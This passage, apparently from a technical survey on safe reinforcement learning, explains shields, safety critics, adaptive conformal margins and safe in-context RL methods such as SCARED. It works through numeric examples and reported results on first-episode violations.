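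Together, the rule and the model define a game. The system chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the model allows, and the system wins if it never breaks the rule. Real environments are rarely hostile, but treating them as opponents covers every possible outcome. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can always stay safe. The computer finds it by elimination, starting with the set $W_0$ of all states that don't break the rule and repeating

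$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : N(s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

until nothing more drops out. Here $N(s,a)$ is the set of states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

Suppose a delivery robot starts in a hall and has to reach a charging dock. It can take a long corridor or turn onto a polished ramp.

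| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | wait | hall |
| Hall | take the corridor | dock |
| Hall | enter the ramp | ramp |
| Ramp | brake or drive on | edge |
| Edge | brake or drive on | fall |
| Dock | wait | dock |

Only the fall breaks the rule. The first round of elimination removes the edge, because both actions there lead to a fall. The second round removes the ramp, because both actions there lead to the edge. The third removes nothing, so the winning region is the hall and the dock, and the shield stops the robot from entering the ramp. A check covering only the next step would allow the robot onto the ramp, because it is still undamaged there, even though it will fall two steps later whatever it does.

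Now suppose braking on the ramp takes the robot back to the hall when the ramp is dry but to the edge when it is wet, and the model doesn't include the weather. The ramp could be wet, so the shield still blocks the robot from entering it. If the model guaranteed a dry ramp, the shield would let the robot enter but not drive any further.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the system can close it again. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, but from 94 it can reach 100, so the shield prevents the valve from opening above 93. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the level is low the shield keeps the valve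 open until the tank holds 4 litres. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

The shield also provably blocks no more than is necessary given the model. For every blocked action, some environment fits the model and all the observations so far, and in that environment the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next.

### What the shield has to know

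The shield needs a model of the safety-relevant dynamics, meaning every way that actions can lead towards a violation. It must also identify the system's current state at the model's level of detail. It doesn't need the reward or the goal. In the water tank, the learner has to discover by trial and error how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need this information.

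The same shield can therefore protect the first episode of any new task in the same environment. If the robot's job changes from reaching the dock to carrying parcels, the ramp is as dangerous as before, and the shield needs no data about parcels. Rule-based guards for language agents separate safety from the task in a similar way. If the shield's model of the environment is right, the shield is also stricter than a limit on expected cost, because no episode breaks the rule.

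This doesn't contradict the two-world argument, since the model already specifies which world the system is in. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable.

The shields were tested on two grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded learners never broke their rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding also sped up learning in most cases. However, these were simulations with fairly simple rules, and the model of the grid worlds was exact.

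### How much risk to allow

If every action carries some risk, the winning region may be empty, which makes a strict shield useless. A probabilistic shield instead calculates, for each action, the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state afterwards. It blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold.

Now suppose braking on the ramp returns the robot to the hall 98% of the time, and driving on gets it to the dock 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, it slides to the edge and falls. Entering the ramp then has a minimum risk of 2%, because the safest plan from there is to brake and take the corridor. Driving on has a risk of 10%.

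| Threshold | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| 1% | take the corridor only |
| 5% | enter the ramp, but then only brake |
| 15% | enter the ramp and drive on to the dock |

A higher threshold gives the robot more ways to make progress. But the middle setting here is worse than either of the others, because it exposes the robot to the danger of the ramp without letting it use the shortcut.

A threshold for each action also doesn't limit the risk over a whole episode. With a 5% threshold, a learner that explores at random could enter the ramp and brake 50 times. Its chance of falling would be $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The 2% figure is for a robot that behaves as safely as possible after its first visit, which an exploring learner doesn't do.

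Somebody also has to supply the probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, so users don't have to write or inspect it. The software computes the shield once, before training. One test has a slippery path beside lava, and another has an opponent that tries to catch the learner. In the second, the software computes the shield for the opponent's worst possible moves, so the learner doesn't have to discover how to escape by trial and error. This makes shields much easier to use in simulation, but somebody would still have to work out the model for a real building or factory.

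### Learning what is dangerous from failures

Without a model, a system can learn a safety critic from data, but the data have to include failures. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) explain in *MESA* that a system needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn how to be safe, but the more of them it produces itself, the less safe it is while learning. Early methods differ mainly in where these examples come from.

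Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collected failures on purpose before the system started to learn its task. For navigation, they placed the system in different parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. They then trained a safety critic to satisfy

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the current state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision that is certain to happen in three steps gives a value of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and a more distant one gives a lower value. When the value of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. This policy learns only to bring the value down, so the task policy can concentrate on reward.

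In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling the others. The method first trained on 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results. Without this early training, it performed much worse. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after the early training reduced performance much less, so most of their information about danger came from data collected before the first episode.

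Across six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was about three times as high. A method can improve this ratio without reducing violations, just by succeeding more often, but in most of the simulated tasks this method was also among the safest. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't get the system out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the system could call a human supervisor at that point, which would help only if the supervisor could act in time.

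In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a system that doesn't need examples of failure in advance. It receives a signal only when it fails, and they say this makes zero failures impossible. To compensate for the lack of data, they train the critic, which estimates the probability of failure, to overestimate it. The system samples up to 100 actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

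In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But failures happened even when the team set the allowed probability of failure to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes.

The method has a proof that limits the probability of failure after every policy update:

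$$P(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the allowed probability and $\zeta$ is the sampling error. $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates danger, $\delta$ limits how far each update can move the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest effect that the new policy's actions have on the risk in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.001$, the fraction inside the brackets alone adds 1.4 to the bound. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out unless $\Delta$ is large enough to bring it below 1. That isn't guaranteed for a critic trained on hardly any failures.

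### Carrying a safety critic to a new environment

Luo and colleagues take most of the failures from other environments. Their tasks include balancing poles of different lengths and controlling simulated legged robots with disabled joints. The same states count as failures in every version of a task, but the behaviour that leads to them changes. They therefore use meta-learning to find starting parameters that let the critic become accurate in a new version after a few updates.

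The training data consist largely of violations, so the critic starts out pessimistic. This is useful on a new task because the critic blocks many actions at first and becomes less strict as the system collects data on its own behaviour. In simulated tests, the method reduced violations in unseen environments by up to half.

But the critic still needs some data from the new environment before learning starts there. This dataset is 10 to 100 times smaller than the training datasets, but somebody or something has to collect it without the adapted critic's protection. Luo and colleagues suggest using accident logs from earlier robot deployments, though a robot with a newly damaged joint wouldn't have any such logs for its new condition.

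### Inferring a hidden change during the episode

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for data from the new environment by adapting the shield while the system acts. In the main tests, a simulated robot has to move around obstacles, and gravity, mass, inertia, friction and damping change at the start of each episode. The robot never observes these parameters, only how it moves.

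The team first trains a set of neural networks, called basis functions, to describe many versions of the physics. The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of their outputs:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

During an episode, the networks $g_i$ stay fixed and only the weights $b_i$ change. The system uses least squares to find the weights that best fit its recent movements. For example, suppose there is one basis function, and it predicts that the robot loses 2 units of speed when it brakes. The robot brakes three times and loses 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 units. The best weight is 0.5, so the shield now predicts a loss of only 1 unit and will block a fast approach to an obstacle sooner. The policy receives the same weights as an extra input, so it can adapt too.

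Fitting a few weights is fast and needs little data, but training the basis functions took 1,000 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps each, collected with a policy that had already learned to move in the simulator.

#### Setting the safety margin

Far from any obstacle, the policy acts freely. Close to one, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. An action counts as safe if

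$$\text{predicted distance to the nearest obstacle} > d + 2\Gamma_t,$$

where $d$ is the distance the robot must keep and $\Gamma_t$ is a margin for prediction error. The margin counts twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle could be wrong. The shield picks at random from the safest of the safe actions. If none qualifies, it picks the one with the best score.

Suppose the robot must stay 0.2 metres away and the margin is 0.05. An action with a predicted distance of 0.35 metres passes, but one with 0.27 doesn't, even though that is more than 0.2. If the floor becomes less predictable and the margin rises to 0.1, the required distance is 0.4 and the shield rejects both actions. If nothing better is available, the shield then has to take the 0.35-metre action.

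The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to estimate how large the next one could be. With 100 past errors, the basic version sets the margin to the 99th smallest, which leaves about a 2% chance that the next error will be larger. This works if the next error is statistically like the earlier ones. A robot's errors change as it moves into new situations, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin throughout the episode.

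#### What the guarantee covers

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin and $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the test. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0$, the bound is 2%, or 20 steps out of every 1,000. If no action passes at a tenth of the steps, the bound rises to 11.8%.

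The proof assumes that the margin is large enough with probability at least $1-\delta$. The adaptive method is designed to achieve this but can't ensure it at every step. The bound is also an average over an infinitely long run, so early violations don't affect it. The shield doesn't apply the margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, because it is still collecting the prediction errors needed to calculate it. During these steps it can predict outcomes, but without any allowance for error, and this is when it has the least information about the new physics.

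#### Measured results

The team tested two kinds of robot on four tasks each, with three random seeds. They combined the shield with a change to training that discourages actions with high expected cost. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation near the end of training, for a standard constrained method alone and with these additions. The last three columns differ in how many actions the shield sampled.

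| Robot and task | Standard method | 10 actions | 20 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| Point, press a button | 1.69 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Point, push an object | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Point, follow a circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
| Car, press a button | 1.89 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.52 |
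| Car, push an object | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Car, follow a circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 1.49 |

Violations fell in seven of the eight tasks with 50 sampled actions, but in only two with 20. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lack of a pattern to randomness in the sampling and to large prediction errors, which can make an unsafe action look safe. No version came close to zero violations, although the team had set the cost limit to zero.

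The gains were sometimes much larger with a different base method. On the circle task with the point robot, violations fell from 13.38% to 2.03% of steps with 20 sampled actions. The combined method also balanced reward and safety well with hidden parameters outside the training range and more obstacles. Two comparison methods also had few violations under these conditions, but earned less reward. The shield's checks ran at about 7% to 29% of steps and made episodes take roughly 5% to 45% longer to compute.

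These results are encouraging for adaptation but less so for first attempts, because the figures are averages over whole episodes and don't show violations during the 100-step warm-up separately. All the tests were also in simulation. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Kwon, Lamp and Feng, uses a related shield for simulated diabetes patients, training on one patient in each group and testing on nine others. The first hours with a new patient matter when controlling blood sugar.

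### When the model is wrong

A formal shield can fail without warning if its model leaves something out. Suppose the water tank's valve can let in 3 litres per second, not 2. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 102.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield might also fail to block unsafe actions after an observation that the model rules out. The shield only has to work where the model is correct, so their game counts such an observation as a win for the system and no longer requires the shield to block anything. Engineers could add an emergency stop for this case, but they would need to know that stopping is safe.

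One remedy is to start with wide limits on what the environment might do and narrow them as measurements come in. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) does this with a formally proved shield whose total probability of failure is capped, typically at around one in a million. Each conclusion drawn from noisy measurements uses up part of this allowance, and the shield skips an update when too little is left. If each update used one in a hundred million, the shield could make 100 of them. The shield may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle or look at the measured values to decide how to use the allowance, because it could then select lucky measurements and narrow the limits too far. The shield is most cautious at the start, as a first attempt requires, provided the initial limits are wide enough.

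Other shields become more cautious where the model fits badly. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an approximate model and makes the shield stricter where the model doesn't match the real system. A small wheeled robot using this method learned in the real world with little human intervention. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the threshold at which a learned safety filter takes over. In simulation, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions, but the paper describes the guarantee as soft. Both methods can respond to a mismatch only after detecting it, which is too late if the first surprise is fatal.

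### When a shield blocks too much

A shield that is too strict can prevent the system from learning that an action is safe. Suppose an action fails once in five attempts, so a learned shield estimates its risk at 20%, though the true risk is 1%. With a threshold of 5%, the shield then blocks the action, and no new data can correct the estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously, so it has to consider exploration beyond the actions that the shield allows. Such exploration conflicts with safety, because the system can't tell in advance whether a blocked action's risk is 1% or 20%.

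Blocking can also interfere with learning. If the robot chooses the ramp and the shield sends it down the corridor, the learning algorithm has to attribute the result to one of those choices. Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute the result to the action the task policy proposed, even though the recovery policy chose a different one. Without this relabelling, the system rarely succeeded at its task, because it kept proposing blocked actions without learning what they led to.

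### What happens when the shield is removed

Relabelling helps the system learn, but it also makes it depend on the shield. The robot learns that proposing the ramp leads safely to the dock, so without the shield it would enter the ramp and fall. Alshiekh and colleagues note that crediting the proposed action can make unsafe actions part of the best policy. Penalising those actions discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the system will stop proposing them. In both cases, they say, the shield has to stay on after learning ends.

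Turchetta and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, aims to produce a learner that is safe by itself. An automatic instructor monitors the learner and resets it to a safer state when it gets close to danger. The instructor can work without a solution to the task or a model of the environment. It picks from a library of reset controllers and learns from earlier learners which one to use at each stage, because the choice affects how much the learner learns. A learner that is always sent back to the start, for instance, gets little practice with the later parts of the task.

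The learner has separate limits on accidents and on interventions. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) summarises the condition that makes it safe to remove the instructor:

$$\kappa_i + \tau_i \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the limit on accidents during training, $\tau_i$ is the limit on interventions and $\kappa$ is the limit on accidents without the instructor. If the final limit is 0.05 accidents per episode, training could allow 0.01 accidents and 0.04 interventions. Even if every intervention had prevented an accident, a policy that met both training limits would have at most 0.05 accidents per episode alone.

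This solves the problem of dependence, but the resets now require prior knowledge. Somebody has to know where the learner is close to danger and supply controllers that can reliably bring it back. The instructor also has to practise on earlier learners, so the first learner in a completely new environment doesn't benefit from a trained instructor.

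## Can a system adapt safely from its own history?

Li and colleagues' running robot adapted to each task without any change to its networks, because one of them summarised everything that had happened so far. In-context reinforcement learning relies entirely on this kind of adaptation. Developers train a network on many tasks and then fix its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On a new task, the network reads a record of its own earlier states, actions, rewards and costs, and acts according to

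$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, H),$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ the current state, $H$ the history and $\theta$ the fixed parameters. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines the approach by this restriction: new experience can change $H$ but not $\theta$. Language models can adapt in a similar way to what is in their prompts.

Fixed parameters are convenient because the machine only has to run the network, not train it. Moeini and colleagues add that retraining on a new task needs careful tuning and can erase earlier skills. Keeping the parameters fixed also means that no update can suddenly replace a tested policy with an untested one, although a longer history can still lead to behaviour nobody has seen before.

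The network seems to do more than recognise tasks it has already seen. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested this with a choice between ten options that gave rewards at different rates. The rewards were mostly under odd-numbered options in training and even-numbered options in testing. The network still learned to choose almost as well as the algorithm that had produced its training data. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that memorised tasks can't explain this kind of result, so the network probably carries out some form of learning while it processes the history.

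### Imitating another learner

Laskin and colleagues call their method algorithm distillation. They first run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and save everything it does, from its first attempts to its best. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the history before it. The algorithm's policy improves over the course of each history, so the network can predict the later actions well only if it learns how the policy improves.

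One test used a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The system observed only its own position and began each new task with an empty history. It improved from episode to episode until it was close to optimal. It learned to improve this well only when its history was long enough to cover two to four episodes. A network trained only on expert episodes mostly failed to explore, since experts don't need to search.

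A learner's history begins with its mistakes, so a network that imitates it faithfully also begins with mistakes, which is a problem for safety. Two of Laskin and colleagues' results suggest ways to shorten this phase. When they kept only every tenth episode of the training histories, the network learned new tasks faster than the original algorithm. They also filled the history in advance with episodes from a partly trained policy. The network improved on that policy, and it reached a near-optimal one sooner when the starting policy was better. But those episodes came from the same task, so on a real machine somebody would first need a policy safe enough to collect them. The experiments also measured only reward.

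Moeini and colleagues built a safe version of algorithm distillation to compare with their own method. The training histories come from a standard algorithm with a cost limit and include costs as well as rewards. At each step, the network also receives two targets: the reward it should still earn and the cost it may still incur. A user can then ask for a cautious or a bold policy without retraining the network.

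This needs a lot of data because the histories have to cover many combinations of the two targets. For the simulated robots, the team collected 2 to 5 million steps per environment and deliberately kept the early phases, which had many safety violations. In later work on safe algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues object that such histories show a policy improving but not how to search efficiently for an unknown goal, so they use a purpose-built teacher instead.

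### A limit on every episode

Moeini and colleagues' own method, SCARED, doesn't imitate another algorithm. It trains the network by trial and error on many simulated tasks, with the aim of solving

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_{c,k}] \le d \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $G_k$ and $G_{c,k}$ are the total reward and total cost of episode $k$, and $K$ is the number of episodes on one task. This is the every-episode demand, and it includes the first episode.

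The usual way to handle such a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty for each unit of cost above the limit is $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. With $K$ limits, there would normally be $K$ multipliers, but Moeini and colleagues use only one. With separate multipliers, developers would have to fix the number of episodes before training. If some training runs were shorter than that, the multipliers for later episodes would change less often, which makes training unstable. The limits also all concern the same kind of cost, so there is no obvious reason to weight them differently.

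But a single price on all costs would also penalise episodes that are already within the budget. SCARED therefore charges only for overruns, and the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[G_{c,k}] - d\big).$$

Suppose the budget is 5, each unit over budget adds 2 to the penalty, and three episodes have expected costs of 9, 4 and 2. Only the first exceeds the budget, by 4, so the penalty is 8. If episodes under budget could offset those over it, the sum would be 4 − 1 − 3 = 0 and the penalty would be 0, even though the first episode's expected cost is almost twice the budget.

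After each change to the policy, the penalty weight changes in proportion to the overrun in the worst episode. With a step size of 0.1, an overrun of 4 raises the weight from 2 to 2.4. The weight falls only when every episode is below the budget. On an unfamiliar task, the first episode will often be the worst, so this rule should put the most pressure on the policy to reduce the overrun there.

The network trains on a new random task and budget every 20 or 50 episodes. It receives the remaining budget as an input at every step. One critic predicts future reward, and another predicts future cost.

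Moeini and colleagues prove that if training settles at a point where neither the policy nor the penalty weight changes, the policy meets the limit in every episode and earns as much reward as any policy that does so. They assume that such a policy exists and that penalizing costs can be equivalent to limiting them. They leave open whether training ever settles at such a point.

Training can enforce the limits only on the tasks it includes, which is a bigger gap for first attempts. The penalty weight $\lambda$ has no role after training, and the theorem does not limit the cost on a task that differs from the training tasks. Whether the policy stays cautious on such a task has to be tested.

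### Hidden obstacles and hidden speed limits

Many earlier tests of in-context learning put the goal in places not used as goals in training. Moeini and colleagues point out that this may be too easy, because if the training goals are on the black squares of a chessboard, a system can reach a white square by blending what it does for the neighbouring black ones. They therefore changed the positions of both the goals and the obstacles between training and testing. The chance of placing an obstacle at distance $x$ from the centre was proportional to $e^{-0.5x}$ in training and $e^{0.5x}$ in testing. In training, a position one cell from the centre had about 4.5 times the weight of one four cells away, and in testing this ratio was reversed.

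The simplest environment was again a 9 × 9 grid, now with 25 invisible obstacles that each carried a penalty of 1 per step. Two others used a simulated point robot and a simulated car with no range sensors, so they could detect an obstacle only by hitting it. The last two used a two-legged and a four-legged running robot with a hidden speed limit. The speed limits used in testing were new but came from the same range as those used in training, which makes these tests easier.

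SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. The other methods failed in different ways:

- Safe algorithm distillation did fairly well on the grid, though it adapted more slowly. With the point robot and the car, its reward improved but its cost didn't fall. On the four-legged robot, its cost rose and its reward fell. On the two-legged robot, as Kwon and colleagues later reported, it never incurred any cost, but its reward was negative in every episode.
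- A standard meta-learning method with a penalty for cost didn't combine safety with good reward in any of the environments.
- Xu and Zhu's safe meta-learning method earned more reward on the running robots, but its violations didn't decrease, even though it could update its parameters during the test.

Neither meta-learning method could look back at earlier episodes when choosing an action. This is a plausible reason for their failure on the grid, where the task is mostly to remember the obstacles. SCARED doesn't seem to have had more resources than safe algorithm distillation, at least on the grid. It used about 1 million training steps and 6 million parameters there, while safe algorithm distillation used about 4 million steps and 25 million parameters.

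SCARED also earned more reward when given a larger budget, and its highest cost in any episode stayed close to that budget. The other methods did not show this pattern. However, these results are averages over many test tasks, so some individual tasks could still have gone far over budget. Kwon and colleagues later raised this objection and measured violations in each episode.

### The first episodes pay for the later ones

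A falling cost curve is good evidence of learning, but it also means that the early episodes had higher costs. The system on the grid finds out where an obstacle is by stepping on it. If 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the 80 cells around the start, a four-cell path to the edge through untried cells would hit 1.25 of them on average, and at least one about 78% of the time. That average exceeds the lowest budget in the tests, which was 1, so the system would have to stand still or turn back early to stay within that budget in expectation.

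Before the first action, the history is empty, and the policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \varnothing)$. Two grids with obstacles in different places look identical at that point, as in the two-world argument, so all of the network's caution must come from training. Each step adds to the history, so the network can start to adapt within the first episode, but only after something happens that distinguishes one grid from another.

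That caution may also be misplaced. Most of the danger in training was near the centre, so a system that had learned to be careful there and less careful further out would have the wrong habit for the test grids. SCARED evidently recovered from any wrong habits it had, but only because hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 1 and did not end the episode.

Moeini and colleagues don't claim to have removed this risk. They say the method needs a cost signal and a sensible budget, and that people should combine it with human oversight and other safety mechanisms.

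### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED's network sees the remaining budget, but nothing stops it from choosing an action that will probably exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that makes this check. Four safety critics read the history and predict the cost of each candidate action from now until the end of the episode, and the shield uses the highest of the four predictions. The action's margin is

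$$b(a) = B - \hat{Q}(a),$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $\hat{Q}(a)$ is the predicted cost. On the grid, the shield checks every action. For robots with continuous controls, it checks eight actions sampled from SCARED's policy.

The shield leaves an action's weight unchanged if its margin is positive and otherwise multiplies the weight by $e^{b(a)}$. Suppose the remaining budget is 3, and the policy chooses action A with a probability of 30% and action B with 70%. The critics predict a cost of 2 for A and 5 for B, so the margins are 1 and −2. A keeps its weight of 0.3, while B's falls to $0.7 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.095$. After rescaling, the system chooses A about 76% of the time but still chooses B about 24% of the time.

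A stricter version excludes B and, if no action has a positive margin, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Kwon and colleagues found little difference between the versions in most environments and preferred the softer one because the critics can be wrong. The shield in their experiments is also looser than the formula suggests, because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the check. With a factor of 1.5 and 20 units left, an action with a predicted cost of 30 still passes.

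Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin can't shrink from one step to the next by more than the learned models' errors. If the chosen action has a margin of 2 and the errors add up to 0.5, at least one candidate at the next step will have a margin of 1.5 or more. But the errors accumulate over an episode. At 0.1 per step, an episode of 75 steps could exceed its budget by 7.5, and by more if the system doesn't always choose the action that uses the least of the budget. They state that the result "does not certify closed-loop safety."

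Their formal goal is also weaker than SCARED's. It requires only that the average cost over all episodes stay within the budget, so a high cost in the first episode is acceptable if later costs are low. The results for the point robot and the car partly fit this pattern. The shield raised the cost at first and began to lower it in the third episode for the point robot and the second for the car.

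| Environment | Episodes averaged | Cost with SCARED alone | Cost with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | all | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged robot | all | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Two-legged robot | all | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Point robot | from the third | 4.0 | 2.99 |
| Car | from the second | 2.95 | 2.37 |

The average cost for the point robot and the car was higher at the start, so the shield didn't make these systems more cautious when they had the least history. One likely reason is that the critics use the same history as the policy, so when it is empty, their predictions also depend entirely on training. The higher average doesn't necessarily mean that more episodes exceeded their budgets, because the budgets ranged from 10 to 50.

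The shield also increased reward everywhere except on the two-legged robot, where reward fell by 39%. The learned model made its largest prediction errors on this robot. In about a fifth of decisions with budget remaining, none of the sampled actions passed the check, and sampling more actions didn't help.

The team also tested the shielded system on the grid without the extra training that teaches the network to predict what happens next. Its average cost was 1.75, slightly worse than SCARED alone. So the check is only useful if the predictions behind it are good.

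### Budgets close to zero

When Kwon and colleagues varied the budget, the shielded system kept its average cost within most of the budgets and earned the most reward in four of the five environments. On the grid with a budget near 1, the shielded system earned a total reward of more than 40 over 50 episodes, while SCARED alone earned less than 10. Each success is worth 1, so the shielded system reached the goal in at least 80% of episodes. It could make a few high-cost searches because the limit applied to the average.

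Average cost over the whole range of budgets fell by only 2.1% for the point robot and 1.0% for the car. The reductions in later episodes were much larger, so the extra cost at the start probably cancelled out much of the benefit.

The violations occurred at budgets close to zero. Kwon and colleagues explain that even a small cost exceeds such a budget, so small errors in the critics matter more. The soft shield probably adds to the problem. Suppose the budget is zero and the critics predict costs of 0.5 and 0.6 for two actions. Both fail the check, and the shield reduces both weights by similar amounts. After rescaling, it favours the action with the lower predicted cost by only about 10% more than the policy did. The same can happen mid-episode once the system has used up its budget.

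This is a serious limitation, because a budget of zero is the natural choice when harm can't be undone. A zero budget is also the hardest case for any system that has to find hidden obstacles by touching them.

### When the history gets too long

More history doesn't always help. Kwon and colleagues trained the point robot and the car on histories of about 20 episodes, then ran them for 100. The point robot's average cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100. The car reached its goal in 91% of runs in episode 20 but in only 4% in episode 50. The networks never received more steps at once than in training, because the oldest steps were dropped, so limiting the length of the history didn't prevent the decline.

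Shorter training histories can improve early behaviour but worsen later behaviour. On the grid, a network trained on about 10 episodes of history had an average cost of 1.1 in its tenth episode, compared with 2.4 for one trained on about 50. By the fiftieth episode, the first network's average cost had risen to 4.7, while the second's had fallen to 0.6. An operator could clear the history before performance declines, but the system would then forget all the obstacles it had found and incur more cost finding them again.

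## How often are limits broken in the first episode?

A system that learns from its own history often does worst in its first episode. The average costs that Moeini and colleagues plot for SCARED fall from episode to episode, but the plot doesn't show how often the first episode exceeds the cost limit. Few papers report that rate, because most measure a different stage of learning or pool many episodes together.

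### What researchers usually report

Many papers test only the final policy. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compare seven safe learning methods on eight simulated tasks. They train each one for 500 million steps and average the final policy's violations over 128 episodes. They report violations during training only in an appendix.

Other papers count failures over all of training. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) divides the number of unsafe steps by the number of training steps. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* does the same with episodes, and studies of safety critics often report total failures. These figures don't show whether the failures came early or late.

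Eckel and colleagues criticise such measures for giving only a general impression of safety during training. They propose measuring the longest run of unsafe steps in each part of training. This comes closer to measuring safety on a first attempt, though each part still contains many episodes.

Even after training, a system can stay within its limit on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. In every combination of method and task they report, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One method met the budget with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

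*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) counted violations in each episode and found a similar problem. In one simulated dilemma, a system trained with a limit on every episode had more than one violation in 10% of episodes. A system trained with an ordinary cost penalty did so in 55%, although the two earned similar rewards.

Neither of these studies reports results for the first episode on a new task separately. *LEAF* (2026), a test of whether robots controlled by AI agents notice and fix their own failures, reports success on the first attempt separately from success within three attempts. Researchers could report safety results the same way.

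### A study that follows every episode

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues plot the violation rate and excess cost for each episode on unseen tasks. They use A-Lag, a version of safe algorithm distillation with an added cost penalty that changes between episodes.

The five environments are the same kinds used to test SCARED, but the grid is larger, with 13 × 13 cells and 50 hidden obstacles. A deployment is a series of episodes on one test task, starting with an empty history. It lasts 50 episodes on the grid, 20 for the point robot and the car, and 10 for the two running robots. There are 32 test tasks on the grid and 30 in each of the other environments. For each of three training seeds, the team ran 15 deployments per task, with randomly drawn budgets and reward targets. This gives 1,440 first episodes on the grid and 1,350 in each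 of the other environments.

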